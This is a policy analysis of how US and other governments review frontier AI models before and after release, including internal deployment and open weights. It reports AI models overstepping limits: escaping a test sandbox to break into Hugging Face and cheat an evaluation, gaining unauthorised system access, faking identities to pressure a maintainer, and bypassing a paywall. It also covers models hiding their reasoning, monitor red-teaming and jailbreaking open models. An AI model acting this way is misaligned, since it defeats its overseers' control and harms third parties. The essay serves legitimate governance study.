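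The process depends on the developer's consent from the start. A developer can work out whether EU or California law applies by calculating its training compute, but the NSA's test is secret, so it has to ask the NSA for its model's score. A developer that never asks may launch before the NSA has seen the model. The test is secret because published questions could end up in a model's training data and would show foreign governments which attacks worry the NSA most.

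The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model three days before sending it to partners and still be taking part. The EU's code treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as suitable for most tests, which is roughly the longest review possible under the American order.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that the review could miss models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The criteria already look narrow because the benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The service also noted that taking part carries a risk, because federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target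 for hackers.

The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the 90-day draft the White House withdrew would have made review mandatory and given the government formal powers to evaluate models. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Making the review voluntary probably mattered more than shortening it, because a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline a voluntary review of any length.

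### CAISI and the unpublished framework

CAISI's agreements with developers predate the order and cover more kinds of danger, including biological and chemical weapons. Under the 2024 agreements, its parent agency, NIST, was to have access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and left out some frontier developers. Coverage improved in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements.

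Outsiders still cannot easily tell what share of the industry's models CAISI tests. Its more than 40 evaluations could cover 40 models, or ten models tested four times each. To calculate the share, outsiders would also need to know how many frontier models the companies finished over the same period and how many of the tests came before release.

Under the June order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, lead the work on frontier models, while NIST only advises. This makes sense for judging cyberattacks, which the NSA understands better than NIST does. But it also gives responsibility for review to an agency that keeps most of its work secret.

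Officials went through the agencies' draft framework on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It was unclear whether that version was final, and the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

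On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), was signed by groups ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns against regulation. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also worried that if only the largest companies knew the framework, it could entrench those companies' models at the expense of smaller and open-source developers.

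This objection is stronger than the usual complaint about secrecy because companies take part voluntarily. A company that has not seen the framework cannot easily decide whether to take part or prepare its model for the tests. The government could publish the timetable, confidentiality rules and appeals process without revealing the test questions.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September relies on their internal controls and on auditors they hire. Mascellino reports that the controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models did this during testing.

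Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

The original accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of its subsidiary xAI, agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

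The dates allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the company's board committee could meet before the auditor has found anything. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", but according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the parties had not fully defined these areas. The companies will therefore have a lot of influence over what their auditors check.

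Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Still, the dates make the accord easier to judge. In January, reporters can ask all six companies who their auditor is, what the auditor can see, and whether it will test models or only read documents about them. A company that cannot answer will have broken a specific public promise.

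Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that negotiated the deadlines. On 9 October the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump’s AI task force starts work*. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards).

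The wording is that of an order, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. It adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Incident reports cannot replace testing because they arrive after something has gone wrong, but they could improve it by showing evaluators what to look for and whether a model that did well in their tests later caused problems.

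Congress could make review compulsory, but a bill stalled in the Senate on the day the companies signed the accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, sought unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, so any one senator could block it. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection is little evidence of how the Senate would have voted.

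A separate bill that Warner introduced in July shows how Congress could take away the right to decline without creating a licence. Under the Secure A.I. Development Act, a developer would have to give the NSA a frontier model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The developer would be fined at least $100,000 for each day it sold the model without complying, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The text from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, and includes risks to public health as well as national security.

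The developer would not need the government's approval and could ignore any advice it received. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes the result as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing. A large company could easily absorb the minimum daily fine. If a delay would cost $200 million, the fines would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to reach the same amount.

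### How officials shaped launches in June and July

The government has other ways to influence a developer. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to an August letter from five Democratic senators, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026).

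The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be about a narrow jailbreak. After private negotiations, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls four days later. The models had been wholly or partly unavailable for 18 days. Trump's order had ruled out using its own review process as a licensing system, but the department had relied on a separate power, export controls.

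OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the model's debut on 9 July, and that Google said it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Within about six weeks, officials had stopped one developer's models, influenced another's launch and received early access to a model from a third.

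By mid-July the administration was reportedly also choosing the users. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) gives the account of CNBC's two unnamed sources, who said both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House insisted that participation was voluntary. Trump's order envisages developers and officials choosing partners together, so the two accounts differ mainly over whether a company could realistically refuse.

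Government pressure can achieve much of what a law requiring review would, but only if developers believe officials will act. In the earlier example, a month of testing cost the developer $200 million and was worth only $150 million to it, so it would decline. Suppose that being shut down by the government would cost it $500 million, and that declining raises the chance of this by 20 percentage points. The threat adds 0.2 × $500 million, or $100 million, to the value of accepting, which brings the total to $250 million, so the developer agrees to the test. If declining raised the chance by only 5 points, the threat would add $25 million and the developer would still refuse.

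The events of June make such a threat more believable, but they do not show that officials punish refusal. Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI, and the senators did not suggest that it had turned down a test. A company that cooperates and still suddenly loses its market may show testers less next time. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 is also ambiguous, because the company may have had its own reasons for caution.

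Pressure also works better on some developers than on others. A company that runs its models on its own servers, sells them abroad and wants federal contracts has a lot to lose by declining review. Officials have less leverage over a company that has already published its weights, and none over a model they don't know exists. Voluntary review may therefore work best on companies that were already fairly willing to be tested.

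### Who controls the pressure

Several parts of the government have used this influence, and their responsibilities overlap. The Commerce Department controlled exports of Anthropic's models, the NSA's director decides which models qualify for review, and the Office of the National Cyber Director has made its own requests. The five senators had to ask which agencies and officials were responsible for judging risk and restricting models. They also asked whether companies could present technical evidence or appeal.

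A developer has few formal protections. Trump's order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company cannot use it to sue if a 30-day review takes 60 days. An informal request is even harder to challenge because there may be no written decision. Officials could also treat a friendly company more gently than a critical one. No public evidence shows that they have, but such favoritism would be hard to detect without published standards.

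The senators, who want a public framework set by law, argued that this unpredictability could push customers toward Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, which shows what investors expected but is much weaker evidence of what customers did. Still, the senators' argument complicates the usual claim that voluntary review protects American competitiveness, because customers can plan around a fixed 30-day test but not around a model that might become unavailable in an afternoon.

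Some observers think the United States already has something close to licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Officials do have a lot of power over the launches they care about, but the current approach reaches only the models they notice and the companies willing to cooperate, whereas a licensing law would apply to every developer it covered.

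### The dispute over British testing

Government pressure can also prevent external safety review. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the United States had tested them. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got access. The official also gave as a reason that "they're American companies."

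Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give UK AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model, as the institute's director acknowledged. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access. The request excluded an experienced second reviewer even though outside organisations were already using the model. Restricting access for a few weeks is reasonable for a model that can find weaknesses in American networks, but this request did not keep the model inside the company.

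The administration then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The restriction lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that UK AISI's access depends on the US government as well as on the developers.

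Anthropic seems to have followed a request from its own government in September, but a simple list of the models UK AISI had tested would make it look as though the company had avoided review.

### The record that would settle the question

To find out whether voluntary review works, Congress or the public would need a record of every frontier model that American developers finish, including those that never went through testing. For each model it would need to show:

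- whether the government asked to test it, and whether the developer agreed, refused or held back at an official's request;
- which version the testers received, with which safeguards removed, and for how many days before its first use outside the company;
- how serious the findings were, and whether the developer already knew about them;
- what the developer changed, such as the launch date, the safeguards or the list of partners, and who made the decision.

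Developers also run their own tests, so a government review may find problems they already knew about. A company might delay a launch after a review because of a problem its own staff had found the week before. Counting every such delay as a success would make the review look more useful than it was. Better evidence that review works would be a serious problem that the developer missed, the reviewers found, and the developer then fixed before release.

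If developers nearly always agreed to review and fixed what the testers found, the case for voluntary review would be much stronger. If a few companies accounted for most of the refusals, or launched despite serious findings, that would favour a law. Even if 19 of 20 models went through full testing, a law would add little for those 19 but could still be worth having if the twentieth was the most dangerous.

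Some of this information would have to stay secret, since an attacker could use a detailed finding to misuse a model. The senators asked the administration, among other things, how it records the changes it asks developers to make, including requests backed by the threat of export controls. They asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, which is a workable compromise. Every few months, the government could publish the number of models tested, refusals, serious findings and changed launches, and give the details to congressional committees in private.

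## Does the danger begin before release?

Even a complete record of pre-launch tests would leave out the models that companies use but never launch. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were already using it "heavily" for coding and other work, and that the company had no plan to release it. Anthropic judged Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which a Commerce Department directive had forced offline two months earlier.

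An AI model can start work as soon as its developer finishes training it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) therefore argues that testing before public release is not enough to manage the risks. Review at release suits most other products. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* gives the example of a faulty brake line, which hardly concerns the public until the car is on public roads.

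### What models do inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because a deployed model does real work, even if no customer sees it. Much of that work is programming, and they cite Amodei's statement that AI wrote about 90 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. Models can also analyse experiments, start training runs and help design their own successors.

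A model often has fewer safeguards and more access inside the company that developed it than in its public version. The public version refuses some requests and cannot change anything on the developer's servers. Researchers at the company may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of their work. They may also let it read private code, edit experiments and direct other AI models. Outsiders who test the public version may therefore learn little about how the internal one behaves.

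Internal models can also change more often than released ones. Customers want a stable product, so developers release models in distinct versions, but a company can keep retraining the model its own staff use. Kwon and Casper point out that a single assessment of an internal model may soon be out of date.

### Three dangers

Apollo Research described two main threats in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A company could lose control of a model it uses to automate AI research, or the company could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. Apollo acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their models internally, so its scenarios were largely predictions.

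Loss of control could begin with an error that one model passes to the next. Researchers often use an existing model to write practice problems for a new one, grade its answers and check the code that trains it. If the older model gives high marks to answers that only look right, the new model learns to produce more of them, and it may later grade its own successor. A scheming model could introduce errors deliberately, for example by weakening a safety test or leaving a flaw in the software that monitors it.

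Human reviewers can catch many such changes, but AI also gives them more to check. Suppose a company's models make a million code changes a year, one in 100,000 is harmful, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones. Reviewers would then miss one of the ten harmful changes. If the number of changes grows tenfold and hurried reviewers catch only 70 per cent of the harmful ones, they would miss 30 out of 100.

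Employees are another danger. Kwon and Casper note that someone with the right permissions could redirect an internal model toward harmful goals, on purpose or by writing poor instructions. A helpful-only model would not refuse. Spies might also recruit such an employee or steal the model's weights, and a model is most valuable to them before anyone else has it.

Secrecy can cause harm even if nobody misuses the model. If a company has a model that can break into most corporate networks, governments that know only the public models will prepare for the wrong threat. In Apollo's worst case, a company uses its hidden lead to undermine democratic government. Kwon and Casper point out that companies' internal choices today determine which models the public gets later, and how soon.

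### What the law requires before release

In the EU, most duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, which the AI Act defines as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business. The Act also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, but that term applies to AI systems, meaning a model plus the software people use to access it. Kwon and Casper argue that the rules can still apply to internal use, because a company that builds its model into a system for its own staff has put that system into service.

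Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, partly supports them. It treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But it excludes models used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A developer could argue that research on a future model is not essential to its current chatbot. The Commission could reply that a model that writes most of the chatbot's code is essential to it.

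The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market, and its definition of "putting into service" refers to use in the EU. If only staff in California use a model, its developer has good grounds to think that the Act does not yet apply.

The Code of Practice covers the period before release. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at points they set in advance, such as a given amount of training compute or a decision to give more people access. They also agree to protect the weights against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves or sabotage the company's work. But the code requires independent evaluators only for the full assessment before a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper note that the detailed report on each model is also due only then. Until then, the AI Office's main document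 is the company's general safety framework, although companies must report serious incidents throughout the model's life.

California's SB 53 is clearer. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

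None of those readers has to test the model, and the developer doesn't have to hire anyone else to test it. Kwon and Casper add that the summaries do not have to include the underlying test results. A developer must review its safeguards before internal use only if it will use the model "extensively", a term they found the law never defines. Anthropic's heavy use of Model 2 would surely count, but another company could decide that use by a few hundred engineers is not extensive.

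According to Kwon and Casper's reading of the version signed in December 2025, New York's law requires similar summaries and also makes developers register with the state. The register helps officials find the companies but not their unreleased models. California protects certain employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law. This is a serious weakness because employees may be the only people who know that a dangerous model exists.

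The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would do little about developers' internal use of their models. It would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but according to Kwon and Casper, its penalties would apply only when a developer released the model.

### How far ahead unreleased models are

The best public evidence on this comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.

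METR's appendix listed four unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The newest, Model 4, scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, the best released model in the comparison.

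A gap of 4.1 points means little by itself, but it is possible to convert it into time:

lead = gap in score ÷ points gained per year

Anthropic's leading models gained about 13.6 points a year on the trend up to early 2026. At that pace, the 4.1-point lead equals about three and a half months of progress (4.1 ÷ 13.6 = 0.3 years). METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which would shrink the lead to about two months.

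Two months is a modest lead, and the figure covers only one company at one moment. It may also be an underestimate. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The best models already get most of the questions right, so a much better model can score only slightly higher.

Even a short lead matters if the unreleased model speeds up work on its successor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate for benchmark scores was a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

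METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If progress doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old rate and other factors 0.2 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's models were helping to build their successors, but people were still in charge of the work.

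Outsiders cannot check these conclusions properly. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect secrets that could help other developers. This may be a good reason to withhold it, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment.

Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows what such secrecy can hide. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speed-up, such as 1.3.

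### How dangerous METR thinks they are

In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through internal use. Anthropic therefore considers this kind of risk greater before release than after.

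METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". They audited Anthropic's reasoning and did not test the models. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

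The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and said its evidence was "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. Their conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because limited ability protects people only until a more capable model is built.

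METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR later updated its review to reflect changes Anthropic planned, which suggests that outside readers can improve a company's argument without running its models.

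### Incidents before release

The clearest case of harm from unreleased models is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. They also breached a second company. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its monitoring did not flag what the models were doing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) attributes the attack to unreleased models, so no test at launch could have prevented it.

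Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and at least two involved models that the public could not yet use. SiliconANGLE reports that an unreleased model was responsible for one of the three incidents that Anthropic announced in July. The fourth, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

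In all four cases, an outside partner had built a hacking test and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the models had been told they were in a simulation. The incidents are therefore better evidence of careless testing than of a model trying to escape. They also show how hard it is for a company to know what its models have done. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August. It then searched 481 million and found no other case as serious.

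Outside evaluators can cause incidents too. During a UK AISI test, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, although the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Because Mythos 5 had a restricted release and was not purely internal, the incident is stronger evidence of the need for secure testing than of the dangers of internal deployment.

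The visa applications are harder to classify because the State Department called the model that submitted them a "testing model", which could mean an unreleased model or a released one that Anthropic was testing. Anthropic told the department in October that the model had submitted 19 applications through a public web form in August and one in May, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Officials processed none of them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the episode prompted the federal task force's order on incident reporting.

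In another episode, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote totals from the state of Georgia during an internal statistics project. Anthropic said the model did not access individual voters' records. A released model could have done the same thing, so an accident inside a company does not necessarily prove that its secret models are more dangerous.

California's reporting rule could miss most of these cases. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

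Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, argue that the incidents reflect a wider problem. At a briefing in September, Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name one. Both companies have admitted that safeguards were off during tests, but Anthropic describes this as standard for cyber evaluations, so these admissions do not show that safeguards are off in everyday work.

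There is also some evidence about everyday work. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the August report disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. METR has also twice had a staff member spend three weeks attacking a company's internal monitoring, first at Anthropic in the spring and then at OpenAI later in the year, with a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

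### Restricted release

Restricted releases, such as Project Glasswing for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Daybreak, fall between internal use and public launch. They give chosen partners time to fix their software before criminals have anything as capable.

A restricted release is more visible than internal deployment and can trigger legal duties. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once its developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A large developer that gives a model to partners for their own security work should therefore have to publish a summary of its risk assessment. EU duties are less certain, because if every partner is American and uses the model only in the United States, the developer can argue that it has not placed the model on the European market.

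Outsiders can also test such a model before the partners receive it. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including its written reasoning, for ten business days, half the minimum that the EU's code treats as suitable for most tests. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

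Partners cannot replace evaluators. A bank that uses Mythos to search its software for flaws has little reason to check whether the model would deceive its makers. The bank also depends on the developer for access, which may discourage it from complaining in public.

The defenders' head start lasts only until a rival releases a similar model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared almost as good as the restricted Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still released a version to the public, relying on safeguards to block the most dangerous uses. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos may still have helped its partners, but it could not stop others from getting a similar ability.

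### Is holding a model back the cautious choice?

The case for keeping a model inside the company is that criminals cannot buy it, every user is an identifiable employee, and the company can monitor use and shut the model down. A law that treated internal use as harshly as public release would also remove one reason for companies to hold models back. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI now want to keep future frontier models internal permanently, while selling products that draw on the models' work.

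Those employees have reason to worry. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said many colleagues no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some of the models reportedly hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it. Anonymous interviews cannot show how common these views are, but the sources know far more about the models than the public does.

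If a model is hard to contain, however, keeping it inside the company removes only some of the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

Whether withholding a model from release reduces the danger depends on the threat. If the main danger is that the model could help an outsider make a pathogen, keeping it in-house is clearly cautious, as long as nobody steals it. If the model might deceive its overseers, keeping it in-house could be the worse choice, because models used inside the company have more access and fewer restrictions than those offered to customers. The company could limit this risk by isolating the model and using it only for safety tests, rather than letting it write the software for its successor.

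A company that keeps its best model for itself loses sales but can still use the model to overtake its rivals. It may also avoid the European requirement for independent testing. The law can therefore give companies an incentive to keep models in-house, although this is not evidence that any developer has done so to avoid review.

### Possible remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for companies. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers report how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Governments would learn from regular reports which models exist and how quickly research is speeding up. But companies would write the reports themselves, and a true statement can leave out a lot, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" does.

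The embedded evaluators that Amodei has proposed could check such statements. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where federal inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it arrives. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

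This is the most promising remedy so far, but it depends on the company's consent. Anthropic could redact METR's evidence, though it could not block METR's conclusions. Partway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A law could help by guaranteeing access and letting evaluators give a government body the evidence that companies redact.

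Extending the arrangement to other companies seems feasible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four took part voluntarily, so the pilot cannot show what a less willing company would allow.

A stricter rule would let companies use only released models for AI research. The model that helped build the next one would then already have gone through whatever review the law required at release, and thousands of outsiders would have had a chance to find its faults. If Anthropic's lead of roughly two months is typical, researchers would be working with slightly older tools, which seems tolerable. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector would need to distinguish experiments on a new model from experiments done by it.

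It could also backfire, because a company that wanted to use a dangerous model for research would have to release it first, which a cautious company should avoid. It would be better to require outside review before a model does important research, whether or not the company ever releases it. Amodei has proposed something similar, a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Evaluators with permanent access could do most of the work in advance, so the review need not delay research for long.

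### What would settle the dispute

Regular figures on the gap between internal and public models would help, especially if they came from every leading developer and covered useful work as well as benchmark scores. If the gap stayed at a few weeks and models contributed little to research, a safety review at release would miss relatively little. If the gap were a year, waiting until release would be much harder to defend, because a model might already have helped build several successors by the time outsiders tested it.

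Comparing incidents would be more difficult. Companies can search their own transcripts but may never learn what a customer does with a model, so a simple count would make internal use look worse than it is. A fair comparison would divide the number of serious incidents by the amount of work the models did. It would also record, for each incident, whether the model was unreleased, which safeguards were on, and whether the model was doing real work or being tested.

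The most direct evidence would come from letting evaluators follow a model from its first internal use to its release. They could record which serious faults appeared early, which of those the company found without help, and whether any had affected another model's training data or code. If nearly all the serious faults appeared only after customers had the model, the case for reviewing it earlier would be weak. If evaluators repeatedly found faults that had already spread to a successor, even a perfect test at release would come too late to prevent that spread.

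## Does publishing a model's weights escape review or widen it?

Publishing a model's weights gives outside testers a much better chance to study it, since all of them can get it on the day of its release, while a model kept inside a company may never reach them. But everyone else gets the weights too, and after that no one can stop people from using the model. This became a more serious problem in 2026, when the best open models became good enough at hacking to worry governments.

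### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor the model's users or switch it off the way Anthropic switched off two models in June. The developer can take down its download page, but the copies people already have will still work.

Users can also change the model. Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can cheaply undo this by training it further (fine-tuning). They can even do so by accident. Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites further work on why safeguards fail after fine-tuning, and on how merging an unsafe model with others can make the resulting model unsafe. A reviewer who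 tests only the version the developer publishes therefore misses the modified versions that people will also use.

Some open models need little altering before they can be misused. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But government testers also found that the safeguards on another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

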